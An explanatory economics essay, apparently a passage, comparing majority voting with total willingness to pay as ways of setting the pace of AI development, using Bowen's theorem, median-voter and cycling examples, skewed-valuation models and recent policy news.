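# Majority choice and total willingness to pay on the pace of AI development

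## Choosing one pace of AI development for everyone

The pace of AI development is how fast companies build and release more capable frontier systems, meaning the most advanced AI at a given time. Everyone lives with the same pace, but people value a change in it very differently. Someone with an illness that no drug yet treats may gain enormously from faster research. Someone whose job is at risk, or who fears that people will lose control of the systems, may want a slower pace and be willing to give something up for it. Two familiar ways to reach a single decision are a majority vote, which counts the people on each side, and a cost-benefit calculation, which adds up how much the change is worth to each person in money. The American economist Howard Bowen showed in 1943 that the two agree only under special conditions. When those conditions fail, a majority can vote for a slower pace even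 though a faster one is worth more in total, or the other way round.

### Why nobody can buy a private pace

In a market economy, people with different tastes can usually make different choices. One household can buy a fast car and its neighbour a slow one. But everyone shares the same pace of AI development. A person can refuse to use chatbots, or can pay for the newest model, but neither choice changes which models exist or how they affect the job market, medicine and bank security. Economists call something that exists in the same amount for everyone a public good, whether or not it is desirable. Gunning (2003), in *Inefficiency of Majority Rule*, a textbook chapter on voting and public spending, suggests calling it a public "bad" when the total benefits never cover the cost. Gunning also describes how people escape shared arrangements they dislike. Two neighbours who split the cost of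 something can end the agreement, and a resident can move to a town with different services and taxes. Neither option works for AI development, because its pace is the same in every town.

The companies are in much the same position. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, point out that each company can slow its own work but not the others', and that the same holds among countries. A company that pauses alone risks falling far behind, and the danger remains because its rivals carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everybody held back. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which according to Fortune (2026)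 asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that becomes necessary.

A company can still do a little by itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, plans to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This delay would slow the shared pace slightly at most, and perhaps not at all if rivals use the time to catch up.

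### What could change the pace

Governments have stronger tools. Licensing would require developers to get official approval before training or releasing a model above some capability threshold. A compute limit would cap the chips or the amount of calculation used in a training run. Export controls on chips have a similar effect, but only on foreign developers. A pause would temporarily stop all frontier development. Subsidies for chips, electricity or research speed development up instead.

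Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He supports export controls and outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside each company, and speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, holds that a regime of restraint would ideally let existing systems keep running. Most people could then keep using the AI they have, and a slower pace would only delay their access to better systems.

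In the United States, the argument has reached Congress through a bill on data centres. The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), introduced in March, would halt new construction until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, calls it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", so the sponsors intend it to affect the pace of development. Several House Democrats urged passage of the bill in November, soon after their party won both chambers, while the Trump administration has pushed for more data centres, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The White House also reached an accord with AI companies in September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's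 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms for the companies as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, give a formal model of an adjustable pace. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology. It cannot undo what it has scaled, and it learns about the dangers both by scaling and by waiting. The firm's payoff is a convex function of society's payoff, so it gives more weight to gains and less to harms than society does. The regulator does not know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the technology may grow by each date and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. But their regulator has a single set of preferences, which stands for those of wider society. The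 model does not cover how to arrive at that set when members of society disagree, which is what votes and cost-benefit sums are supposed to do.

### Five people and one proposal

Suppose five people must decide whether to move from the present pace of AI development to a somewhat faster one. Each person's valuation is the amount of money, positive or negative, that the change is worth to them. Eve gains from the change, and her valuation is her willingness to pay (WTP), the most she would pay to get it. The other four lose a little. Their WTP is the most they would pay to prevent the change, and it appears in the table as a negative number. They also have a willingness to accept (WTA), the least they would accept as compensation for the change.

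| Person | Valuation of the faster pace, by WTP | WTA | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −$400 | $700 | No |
| Ben | −$300 | $600 | No |
| Carla | −$200 | $500 | No |
| Dev | −$100 | $400 | No |
| Eve | +$2,000 | – | Yes |

The median valuation is the middle one when all five are ranked, which is Carla's −$200. The mean is the sum divided by the number of people, or +$1,000 divided by five, which is +$200. The faster pace loses the vote four to one, even though the sum of the valuations is positive.

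The gap is due to skew. A distribution is skewed when it is asymmetrical, and its longer tail, here Eve's gain, pulls the mean away from the median. If Eve stood to gain $20,000 instead, Carla would still be in the middle. The vote also doesn't reflect intensity, which is how much a person cares about the outcome, only which side they are on. Ana and Dev each have one vote, although Ana's loss is four times Dev's.

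In Gunning's diagram of the same situation, one of three voters would gain more than the other two together would lose, but the majority rejects the proposal. In a companion diagram, two voters would gain and the third would lose more than their combined gains, and the proposal passes. The neglected minority can therefore be either winners or losers. With AI, the long tail could consist of people who expect a fortune or a cure from a faster pace, or of people who would give up nearly everything they own to avoid a catastrophe.

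The total also depends on how losses are measured. The four losses add up to $1,000 by WTP and $2,200 by WTA, and only the second figure is more than Eve's gain. Eve would outbid the others if everyone had to pay for the pace they wanted, but she could not afford to buy their consent. The numbers in the table are invented, but there is reason to expect some gap of this kind when the stakes are large, because people can't pay more than they have but can demand more than that as compensation. Choosing WTP in effect assumes that people who like the present pace must pay to keep it, while choosing WTA assumes that they already have a right to it.

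### When the median voter decides

A real decision on pace would involve many possible levels, not just a yes or a no. In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black worked out what majority voting does in such cases. Every possible pace can be placed on a line from 0, meaning no further advance, to 10, meaning as fast as companies can go. If five voters' favourite levels are 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9, level 4 beats any higher level because the voters at 2, 3 and 4 prefer it, and it beats any lower level because the voters at 4, 6 and 9 prefer it. The voter at 4 is the median voter, with two voters on each side. In *Duncan Black*, a set of lecture slides on Black's paper, Vlek restates his theorem that the committee adopts the median motion. There can't be a second winner, because at most one motion can have a majority over every other. If the voter at 9 moves to 10, or comes to care ten times as much,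 the result is still 4.

The theorem requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each voter has one favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it in either direction. Much of the public argument about AI fits this pattern. For instance, Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI forgoes its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless. This view is single-peaked, with its peak somewhere in the middle.

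Some people, however, would take either a full stop or full speed over anything in between. They may think that a partial slowdown gives up the benefits, and the lead over rival countries, without removing the danger. This is a coherent opinion, and it can wreck the median result. Take three voters:

- A cautious voter ranks a full stop first, a slow pace second and full speed last.
- A moderate voter ranks a slow pace first, full speed second and a full stop last.
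- An all-or-nothing voter ranks full speed first, a full stop second and a slow pace last.

In paired votes, a full stop beats a slow pace, the slow pace beats full speed, and full speed beats the full stop, each by two to one. Every option loses to another, so no single pace is what the majority wants, and the result depends on the order of voting. If the group first votes between the stop and the slow pace, then between the winner and full speed, it ends up with full speed. If it starts with the slow pace against full speed, it ends up with a stop. In a large electorate, this happens only when there are enough all-or-nothing voters to tip one of the paired votes.

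The theorem also does not extend to elections in which candidates differ along more than one dimension, as Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) note in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, and pace seldom comes up alone. At the event in support of the data-centre moratorium, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine spoke of energy prices, a strained grid and dirty air and water, according to the Times Republican. A voter could want fast AI and no data centre nearby. With two such dimensions, usually no policy beats all the others, and whoever sets the agenda gains power over the outcome. Caplin and Nalebuff partly solve this problem by showing that, under certain conditions, no rival can defeat the favourite policy of the mean voter, the one at the average position, if a change requires a 64% majority. But averaging voters' positions does not average their money valuations, because a voter's position does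 not show how much he or she would pay to get there.

### Three standards for a good pace

What a majority would choose is therefore one standard, with a definite answer when some pace beats all others.

The efficient pace is the one that maximizes the sum of everyone's money valuations and, for a fixed population, their mean. Gunning's rule for any public good is to supply it until the sum of the marginal benefits equals the marginal cost. For AI development, this means going faster until one more small step would bring losses to some people as large as the gains it brings to others. Gunning adds that economics identifies the efficient quantity but not the best distribution of the gain. In the example with Eve, the faster pace is efficient as measured by WTP, even if the four who lose receive no compensation.

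The utilitarian pace is the level at which total wellbeing is greatest. It equals the efficient pace only if a dollar is worth the same to everyone, and a thousand dollars matters more to a cleaner than to a millionaire. If Eve is rich, a dollar might add only a quarter as much to her wellbeing as to that of the others. Her $2,000 gain from the faster pace would then be equivalent to $500 for them, which is less than their $1,000 in losses, so the faster pace would lower total wellbeing even though it raises the money total. Her gain and their losses would balance if a dollar added half as much to her wellbeing as to theirs. If Eve is instead a poor patient waiting for a treatment, a dollar adds more to her wellbeing than to theirs, and the case for speed is stronger than it is when measured in money. These calculations require comparing one person's wellbeing with another's. Gunning reminds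 students that they must assume this is possible, and many economists have been unwilling to make that assumption.

All of these standards depend on who is counted. An American vote or cost-benefit study would leave out most of the people affected by the pace of AI development.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of US adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Those shares suggest how a vote between a slower and a faster pace would go. They do not determine which pace has the greater total value, because very large gains to the 8% from a faster pace could outweigh small losses to the 64%. It is just as possible that the majority also has the larger stakes, in which case the vote and the total would favor the same pace. Does the pace a majority would choose differ from the pace with the greatest total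 value, and if so, in which direction and by how much? What should a democracy do about any difference?

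## Bowen's theorem on when majority voting is efficient

In *The Interpretation of Voting in the Allocation of Economic Resources*, Bowen (1943) examined what a vote can reveal about the right amount of "social goods", his term for public goods. His theorem is that a majority vote picks the efficient amount if voters split the cost equally and their valuations are spread symmetrically around the middle one.

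### Deriving the result

Suppose five residents must decide how many hours after dusk to keep their streetlights on. Each nightly hour costs $100 a year, which they split equally at $20 each. They differ in how much they value extra lighting, but for all of them, each additional hour is worth $5 less than the one before.

| Resident | Value of extra lighting, per hour, starting from none | The same, once the lights run for four hours | Preferred hours |
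|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | $30 | $10 | 2 |
| Gus | $35 | $15 | 3 |
| Hana | $40 | $20 | 4 |
| Ivo | $45 | $25 | 5 |
| Jill | $50 | $30 | 6 |

Economists call these values marginal rates of substitution. A person's rate is the amount of other spending they would give up for a little more of the public good.

More lighting is worth its cost as long as the five rates add up to more than $100, and at four hours they add up to exactly $100. With any less lighting, each resident could pay a little less than the extra light is worth to them and together they would still cover its cost, so everyone would be better off. With any more, cutting back would save more money than the lost light is worth to them. Four hours is therefore the efficient amount.

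Each voter compares only their own rate with their own $20. Hana's rate falls to $20 at four hours. Fay and Gus want less and Ivo and Jill want more, so four hours also wins the vote.

For the general argument, let N be the number of voters, c the cost of one more unit, and mᵢ voter i's marginal rate at a given level of the good.

- Efficiency requires m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N = c. Dividing both sides by N, the mean rate must equal c/N.
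- A voter who pays c/N wants more whenever mᵢ is above c/N and less whenever it is below. The vote therefore settles where the median rate equals c/N.

The two levels coincide if the mean and median rates are equal there. Symmetry in the rates guarantees this, although the mean and median of an asymmetric set can also be equal by chance. The first condition is now named after Paul Samuelson, who published it in 1954, but in *Allocation and Distribution*, a lecture for economics students, Bergstrom (2002) credits both Bowen and the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl with understanding it earlier.

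Bowen also described a way to hold the vote, in which voters start from the status quo and vote on one increase after another until one fails to win a majority (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2016, *Optimal Voting Rules*).

### When the assumptions fail

Symmetry is the easiest assumption to break. Suppose Jill has been robbed on the street, so her starting value is $100 instead of $50. At four hours the rates now add up to $150, and they don't fall to $100 until the sixth hour. But the majority still chooses four hours, because Hana is still in the middle.

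Unequal cost shares can distort the result even when valuations are symmetric. If Jill in the original table pays $60 of every $100 and the others pay $10 each, the other four want four, five, six and seven hours, and Jill wants none. The median is five hours, one more than is efficient. Some evidence suggests that real voters respond to their share of the bill in this way. In *Income Inequality, the Median Voter, and the Support for Public Education*, Corcoran and Evans (2010) studied US school districts from 1970 to 2000 and found that local spending rose where inequality reduced the median voter's share of taxes.

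Bowen's result also requires everyone to vote. If Ivo and Jill don't vote, the median of the remaining three is three hours. Abstention distorts the outcome less when the people who abstain are those who care least. Krishna and Morgan (2015), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, give conditions under which a large election with costly voting produces the utilitarian outcome.

Voters must also be sincere. If Hana votes against the fourth hour in exchange for Gus's support on some other matter, the street ends up with three. Exaggerating does not help, however. If Jill claims to want 16 hours, the median is still four. If the street used the average of the stated preferences instead, her claim would raise the result from four hours to six, which is what she wants. In a 1907 letter that Gershkov and colleagues quote, the statistician Francis Galton objected that averages give power to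 "'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". Gershkov and colleagues also point out that if no money changes hands, a rule that always makes honesty the best policy cannot take account of how strongly voters feel (they set aside rules that pick at random). Majority voting therefore encourages honesty partly because it ignores strength of feeling.

Single-peakedness comes from the assumption that each extra hour of lighting is worth less than the one before. Suppose instead that Hana, Ivo and Jill all get home in the sixth hour after dusk. Light in that hour is worth $400 to each of them, and light in the earlier hours is worth nothing. If they judge each hour on its own, they vote down the first one because they would each pay $20 for no benefit. The street then stays dark, even though six hours of light would have cost $600 and been worth more than $1,200.

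The result also depends on who writes the ballot. If an official offers the original five residents six hours or none, Hana, Ivo and Jill all prefer six, and the street gets two hours too many. *The Efficiency of the Supply of Public Education* (Bergstrom, Roberts and colleagues, 1986) cites several economists who suspected officials of using control over the ballot to push spending above what the median voter wants.

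Finally, the tax must not discourage work. *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* (Bergstrom 1993) shows how the efficiency condition changes when a tax does discourage work. If a 1% rise in the tax rate brings in only 0.8% more revenue, another dollar of public spending must be worth at least $1.25 in total before a tax increase can benefit everyone.

### Skewed incomes and the pseudo-Lindahl tax

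Valuations can be asymmetric even when people have the same tastes. Bergstrom points out in *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?* (1981, reprinted from 1979) that majority voting is inefficient if incomes are skewed, even if everyone has identical preferences and pays an equal tax share. Richer people can give up more for the same benefit, so a long tail of high incomes produces a long tail of valuations.

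Suppose five households have incomes of $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $160,000. Each has the utility function X⁹Y, where X is its own private consumption and Y is spending on the public good, so each wants to devote a tenth of its income to the public good. If all five pay the same amount, the middle household's preference wins the vote, and each pays $4,000, or $20,000 in total. The efficient total is a tenth of all income, which is $30,000. If they all pay the same percentage of income instead, they vote unanimously for a rate of 10%, which raises $30,000.

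The economist Robin Barlow argued in 1970 that Michigan's school districts spent too little for a similar reason. He claimed, roughly, that majority voting supplies too little when valuations rise faster with income than tax shares do. Bergstrom's *A Note on Efficient Taxation* (1973) found that this is true under some fairly plausible extra assumptions, but not in general.

Lindahl proposed an older and more ambitious remedy, in which each person pays a price equal to their own marginal rate at the efficient level. With the valuations in the table, Fay would pay $10 per hour of lighting, Gus $15, and so on up to $30 for Jill, and all five would then want four hours. The rates are hard to find out, because anyone who understates theirs gets a lower price.

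Bergstrom's 1979 paper proposes a compromise, which it calls a pseudo-Lindahl equilibrium. The government sets taxes according to income and other traits it can observe, and people then vote on the amount. It doesn't need to know what the good is worth to Fay in particular, only how valuations tend to vary with those traits. Some people will still value the good more than their tax bill suggests, and others less. If those errors are symmetric around zero, then at the efficient level as many people want more as want less, and the vote stops there. (The name has since acquired a second meaning. Gul and Pesendorfer (2025), in *Pseudo Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*, apply it to an artificial market for choosing among a finite set of options.)

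This remedy works only if the tax schedule fits the public good. Goodman and Porter (1985) argue that majority voting under a fixed tax structure does not reliably produce the efficient amount of a public good, so a community that wants an efficient result should choose its taxes and the amount together.

### When there is only one efficient level

In the street example, each person's rate depended only on the hours of lighting, not on how much money they had. Economists call such preferences quasi-linear. Utility takes the form Xᵢ + Bᵢ(Y), so each extra dollar of private consumption adds the same amount to utility. Without some assumption of this kind, there may be no single efficient amount to compare with the result of a vote.

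Bergstrom's lecture illustrates this with a household of two. Claude's utility is XY² and Dorothy's is XY, where X is a person's private consumption and Y is a good they share, so Claude cares more about the shared good. They have 100 units to divide between private consumption and the shared good. If their private consumption must be equal, the efficient division is 20 units each and 60 shared. If Claude gets 30 units and Dorothy 5, the efficient shared amount is 65. If Claude gets 10 and Dorothy 35, it is 55. All three divisions are efficient because neither person could gain without the other losing, so the efficient shared amount depends on how private consumption is divided. Bowen seems to have seen the problem, since he drew his curves "assuming a correct distribution of income", but in Bergstrom's view he did not discuss it as clearly as one might wish.

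*Independence of Allocative Efficiency from Distribution in the Theory of Public Goods* (Cornes and Bergstrom, 1983) identifies, subject to some regularity conditions, exactly which preferences make the efficient amount of a public good independent of how private money is distributed. Each person's utility must have the form A(Y)Xᵢ + Bᵢ(Y), where Y is the amount of the public good and Xᵢ is person i's private money. People may differ in how much they like the public good, through Bᵢ, but the good must change the usefulness of private money in the same way for everyone, through the shared A. When a dollar then moves from one person to another, their marginal rates change by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the sum of the rates stays the same. Quasi-linear utility is the special case in which A is constant. The five households above also have preferences of this type, which is why their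 efficient total was $30,000 however the tax was divided.

Quasi-linearity is convenient but unrealistic. It implies that rich towns would choose the same public goods as poor ones, which the evidence strongly refutes, according to Bergstrom's lecture. It also implies that a person would accept the same amount as compensation for a loss as they would pay to prevent it, provided they had the money. Ana's preferences in the earlier vote on AI's pace can't be quasi-linear, because her WTA ($700) was greater than her WTP ($400). The gap may not matter much for small changes, but a change in pace that ends someone's career also changes what they can afford to pay for anything else.

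### Does a large population help?

A yes-or-no vote requires a weaker condition than exact symmetry, which is too much to expect of any real electorate. The Canadian mathematician Marcus Pivato studied this condition in a 2015 paper, "Condorcet Meets Bentham", which Manski (2024) describes in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*. For each person, take the utility of the proposal minus the utility of the status quo. If the median and the mean of these differences have the same sign, the population is "concordant", and the majority chooses the option with the greater total utility. This can hold even when the distribution is quite skewed.

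If people's utility differences are independent draws from a concordant distribution with a finite mean, the vote and the total may disagree by chance in a small committee, but they almost certainly agree as the population grows. If the distribution is not concordant, a larger population makes disagreement more certain. For example, in a population where 64 people lose $1,000 each from a faster pace, 28 are indifferent and 8 gain $12,000 each, the median is −$1,000 and the mean is +$320. Multiplying the size of every group by a million changes neither figure.

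Pivato called concordance "a mild assumption". Manski is more cautious and shows how little we can infer from a vote without it. Suppose wellbeing runs from 0 to 1, everyone is at 0.7 under the status quo, and 60% vote for a proposal. Under the proposal, supporters must be between 0.7 and 1, and opponents between 0 and 0.7. Average wellbeing could then be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.88, so the vote doesn't establish whether the proposal would raise or lower it. If the aim is to keep the largest possible mistake small, the status quo is the better choice, because switching could lower average wellbeing by 0.28, while staying could forgo a gain of at most 0.18. Manski's general rule is to adopt a proposal only if its share of the vote exceeds the present level of wellbeing, so the better off a society is, the larger the majority it should require for change.

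Another way to adjust the threshold uses the average strength of feeling on each side. *Garbled Elections* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2006) shows that the best threshold is b/(1 + b), where b is the average loss among opponents divided by the average gain among supporters. A simple majority is right when b is 1. If opponents stand to lose twice as much on average as supporters stand to gain, the proposal should need two-thirds of the vote. With this threshold, a large electorate comes close to full efficiency if the average valuation is clearly different from zero and there is a known limit to how much any one person can gain or lose. If neither condition holds, even the best threshold can do no better than a coin toss, because many barely affected voters outvote a few whose lives depend on the result.

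The danger is greater when a few voters have far more at stake than the rest. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (2025) has an example in which two people each have almost even chances of a large gain and a vastly larger loss, while everyone else stands to gain or lose one unit. In this example, requiring unanimity does best on average among rules that count all votes equally and ignore the intensity of preferences. The result depends on the extreme numbers, but some people describe the stakes of AI in much the same way.

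### Which assumptions fit the pace of AI

The assumption of single-peaked preferences fits fairly well, except for people who think a partial slowdown is worse than either extreme. In a referendum with two options, we can reasonably assume that people vote sincerely, but not that everyone votes.

Of Bowen's assumptions, equal cost shares fits the pace of AI development worst. The costs of a change in pace, such as a lost job or a delayed treatment, are mostly not taxes, and no legislature decides how to divide them. Bowen's argument can be adapted by subtracting each person's costs from their benefits, as Schmitz and Tröger do. The majority's pace is then the one at which the median net valuation of a further small increase is zero, and the efficient pace is the one at which the mean is zero. This removes the need for equal shares, but the result now depends on the net valuations being symmetric,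 and unequal costs can easily make them asymmetric. When Jill paid $60 per hour of lighting, the net valuations at four hours were $0, $5, $10, $15 and −$30. Their sum was zero, so four hours was efficient, but three of the five residents wanted more light.

It would be a coincidence if the net valuations of AI's pace were symmetric. A pseudo-Lindahl tax could in principle correct for part of the asymmetry, since a government can observe income, occupation and shareholdings. But much of the disagreement between people who otherwise look alike may come from how much they fear a catastrophe, which a government can't observe.

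Valuations of AI are not independent either. If a new model turned out to be dangerous, nearly everyone's valuation of speed would fall at once. Gershkov and colleagues prove that when voters' preferences move together like this, no single majority threshold comes close to the best result, even in a very large electorate. The required majority has to vary with the option on the ballot. Nebraska's property tax rules work a little like this. The legislature can match inflation by a simple majority, needs three-quarters for larger increases of up to 5%, and must hold a referendum to exceed 5%. A comparable rule for AI would require a larger majority for a bigger departure from the present pace.

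The lack of a tax bill also makes valuations harder to measure. *Micro-Based Estimates of Demand Functions for Local School Expenditures* (Bergstrom, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1980) used a survey that asked 2,001 people in Michigan whether state and local governments should spend more, less or about the same on local schools. It then asked those who said "more" whether they would still want it if their taxes went up. Among homeowners, 25% wanted more, 17% wanted less and 58% were content. Because the economists could work out what an extra dollar per pupil would cost each respondent, they could estimate how demand for schooling varied with its price. The 64% of US adults who told pollsters that AI was developing too quickly faced no such price, so economists can't estimate their valuations in the same way.

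## How a skewed population splits the majority's pace from the efficient pace

The earlier example has a population of 100, in which 64 people would lose $1,000 each from a faster pace of AI development, 28 are indifferent and 8 would gain $12,000 each. The dollar amounts are invented, but the groups of 64 and 8 match the shares of US adults in the September 2026 poll who thought AI was developing too quickly and too slowly, respectively.

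If the indifferent people don't vote, the faster pace loses by 64 votes to 8. The median valuation is −$1,000, because the 50th and 51st people, ranked from the largest loss to the largest gain, are both among the 64 opponents. But the gains total $96,000 and the losses total $64,000, so the majority rejects a pace with a net value of $32,000, or $320 per person.

### The break-even ratio

Suppose n₊ people gain G each on average and n₋ people lose L each on average. The faster pace is efficient when n₊G is greater than n₋L, which is the same as

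G/L > n₋/n₊.

The vote and the total give different results only if the average gain divided by the average loss is greater than the ratio of opponents to supporters. Here that ratio is 64/8, or 8, and the average gain is 12 times the average loss. If the eight supporters gained $8,000 each, the total would be zero, and if they gained less, the vote and the total would give the same result. The 28 indifferent people bring the mean closer to zero but don't affect the break-even point.

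The same condition can be written as a voting threshold, which Schmitz and Tröger give as b/(1 + b), where b is the average loss divided by the average gain. With b equal to 1/12, the proposal should pass if it gets more than one vote in 13, or 7.7%. It gets 8 votes out of 72, or 11%, so it passes. But a rule that let 8% of voters overrule the rest would look absurd, and whoever wrote it would need to know b in advance.

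A close vote is a poor guide to total willingness to pay. If 51 people oppose a change and 49 support it, the total favors the change if supporters are willing to pay, on average, just over 4% more than opponents. If 90 oppose it and 10 support it, supporters have to be willing to pay more than nine times as much on average.

A simple majority is right when b is 1. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023) proves that majority rule between two options also does best for expected welfare, whatever distribution people's utilities come from. But the proof uses the same distribution for both options, so neither side is expected to have stronger feelings. It is doubtful whether that holds for the pace of AI development.

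### One person can reverse the total

If one of the 64 cautious citizens loses $40,000 from the faster pace instead of $1,000, the total falls from +$32,000 to −$7,000 and the mean from +$320 to −$70. The median is still −$1,000 and the vote is still 64 to 8, but the vote and the total now agree. They would agree for any loss above $33,000 for this person. The disagreement returns if one of the eight supporters also gains $20,000 instead of $12,000.

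Small differences in the tail of a distribution can change the mean greatly but have essentially no effect on the median. Carson and Hanemann make this point in a handbook chapter on contingent valuation, the practice of asking people in surveys what a change is worth to them.

A loss of $40,000 is plausible for someone who fears a catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a representative person would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The loss could be larger still if measured by willingness to accept (WTA), which a person's wealth does not limit. If even one of the 100 people would refuse every sum, the total measured by WTA is negative however much the others gain, so that person in effect has a veto.

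The tails are also hard to survey. Suppose one in every hundred people in a large country is like the citizen who loses $40,000, and the rest are like the other 99. A random sample of 100 would include nobody like that citizen about 37% of the time. A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly get the median right, but the standard error of the mean would be about $168, more than twice the size of the true mean of −$70. Distinguishing −$70 from zero at the usual 95% confidence level would take roughly 22,000 respondents.

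Valuations of existing AI products have a long tail too. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,908 American users in March 2026. They offered each user a randomly chosen amount, from $1 to $500, to give up all AI chatbots for a month. The median user would have accepted about $11, while the mean valuation was $124.50. Across 115 million users, the mean gives a total value of $172 billion a year, whereas the median would give about $16 billion.

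Even the mean depends on the economists' choice to stop counting at $500. They acknowledge that this probably makes the estimate too low, since 12% of respondents refused the $500 offer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fit a log-logistic curve to the answers. By Carson and Hanemann's formula, such a curve has an infinite mean if the coefficient on the logarithm of the price is 1 or less. Given the median and the cap, a coefficient of exactly 1 would produce a mean of about $44. The reported mean is almost three times as high, so the coefficient must be below 1, and without the cap the curve would imply that a month of chatbot access has an infinite average value. The true average can't be infinite, but the result shows how little the data constrain the highest valuations. The survey also covers only access to existing chatbots, so it doesn't measure what users would gain or lose from a faster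 pace.

The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) provides an example for a good that everyone shares. It includes a survey of what people in several countries would hypothetically pay each year towards a new particle collider. In Japan the median was zero and the mean was 10 Swiss francs. A compulsory yearly contribution of 5 francs per person would therefore cost half of what the collider was worth to the Japanese public, but it could not win a majority because at least half would pay nothing.

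Economists who report a single figure for willingness to pay have to choose between the mean and the median. Carson and Hanemann explain that the mean corresponds to the Kaldor–Hicks test, which approves a change if the winners could in principle compensate the losers, while the median corresponds to majority voting. They call the choice "essentially a value judgment".

### Choosing among many levels of pace

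The result of a yes-or-no vote is either efficient or inefficient. When voters choose among many possible paces, the majority's choice can also be somewhat too fast or too slow, and a simple model measures the resulting loss.

Let p be the pace, starting from 0 for no further advance. Person i gets a net benefit, in dollars, of

aᵢp − cp²/2.

Here aᵢ is the value, per unit of pace, that person i places on the first small step, and this value falls by c with each unit of pace. At pace p, another small step is worth aᵢ − cp per unit, so the person's favourite pace is aᵢ/c, where that value reaches zero. For now, c is the same for everyone.

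- These preferences are single-peaked, so the majority chooses the median favourite, median(a)/c.
- The average benefit is mean(a)p − cp²/2, which is greatest at mean(a)/c. This is the efficient pace.
- Putting both levels into the average benefit and subtracting gives the loss per head from following the majority: (mean(a) − median(a))²/(2c).

Suppose c is $100, the median of a is $400 and the mean is $600. The majority chooses a pace of 4, with an average benefit of $1,600. The efficient pace is 6, with an average benefit of $1,800, so the majority's choice costs $200 per head. This loss grows with the square of the gap between the mean and the median, so a small gap hardly matters. If the mean were $800, the gap would be twice as large and the loss four times as large, at $800 per head.

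The formula also applies when the tail is on the cautious side. If the median is still $400 but a few very worried people bring the mean down to $200, the majority still chooses a pace of 4, while the efficient pace is 2. The loss is again $200 per head, which is the whole benefit of the efficient pace, because the average benefit at a pace of 4 is zero.

To see how large the gap might be, suppose a is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. Lognormal distributions are often used to describe quantities like incomes, which have a few very large values and none below zero. The mean of a is then exp(σ²/2) times the median, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm.

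| σ | Efficient pace ÷ majority's pace | Share of the greatest possible benefit that the majority's pace delivers | Share of people who want the efficient pace or faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 99% | 40% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 85% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 3.08 | 54% | 23% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 25% | 16% |

The difference between the majority's pace and the efficient pace is very small at a σ of 0.5, but at a σ of 2 the majority's choice gives up three-quarters of the possible benefit. The ratio of mean to median among chatbot users was about 11, which implies a σ of roughly 2.2 if the distribution is lognormal. The efficient pace cannot be faster than companies are able to go, so at the largest ratios it would be their maximum speed.

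Assuming a lognormal distribution also fixes the direction of the gap between the two paces, because it excludes people whose aᵢ is negative, who dislike even the first step and would want a full stop. How far their aᵢ falls below zero doesn't affect the median, but it can lower the mean without limit.

Hotelling and Solomons showed in 1932 that the mean and the median of a distribution are never more than one standard deviation apart. In the model of pace, the loss per head is therefore at most the variance of a divided by 2c. *Voting on multiple issues* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2019) assumes the same quadratic losses and cites this inequality, which implies that majority voting achieves at least 50% of the best possible welfare for any distribution of preferences.

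The 50% guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Gershkov and colleagues measure welfare by the squared distance between the outcome and each person's favourite. Even the best single pace leaves most people some distance from their favourite, and the guarantee is that majority voting at most doubles the average squared distance. If benefit is measured against no advance at all, the majority's pace can deliver 25% of the possible benefit, as in the last row of the table, or none, as in the example with the worried minority.

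The gap can also be large without a long tail. According to a statistics page from East Carolina University, the distribution that comes closest to the one-standard-deviation limit is a population split almost evenly into two camps. Suppose 49 people want a pace of 2 and 51 want a pace of 8. The majority chooses 8, while the mean favourite pace is 5.06. If two people switch from 8 to 2, the majority's pace drops to 2, but the mean falls only to 4.94. A handful of people can therefore swing the vote in a polarised population, whereas in the earlier 100-person example one person could reverse the total without changing the vote.

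### Why people's favourite paces are not enough

Averaging everyone's favourite pace would give the efficient pace only if everybody had the same c. But some people care a great deal about small departures from their favourite pace, and others would hardly notice them.

If each person has their own cᵢ, their favourite pace is aᵢ/cᵢ. The efficient pace is mean(a)/mean(c), which is the average of the favourite paces weighted by cᵢ.

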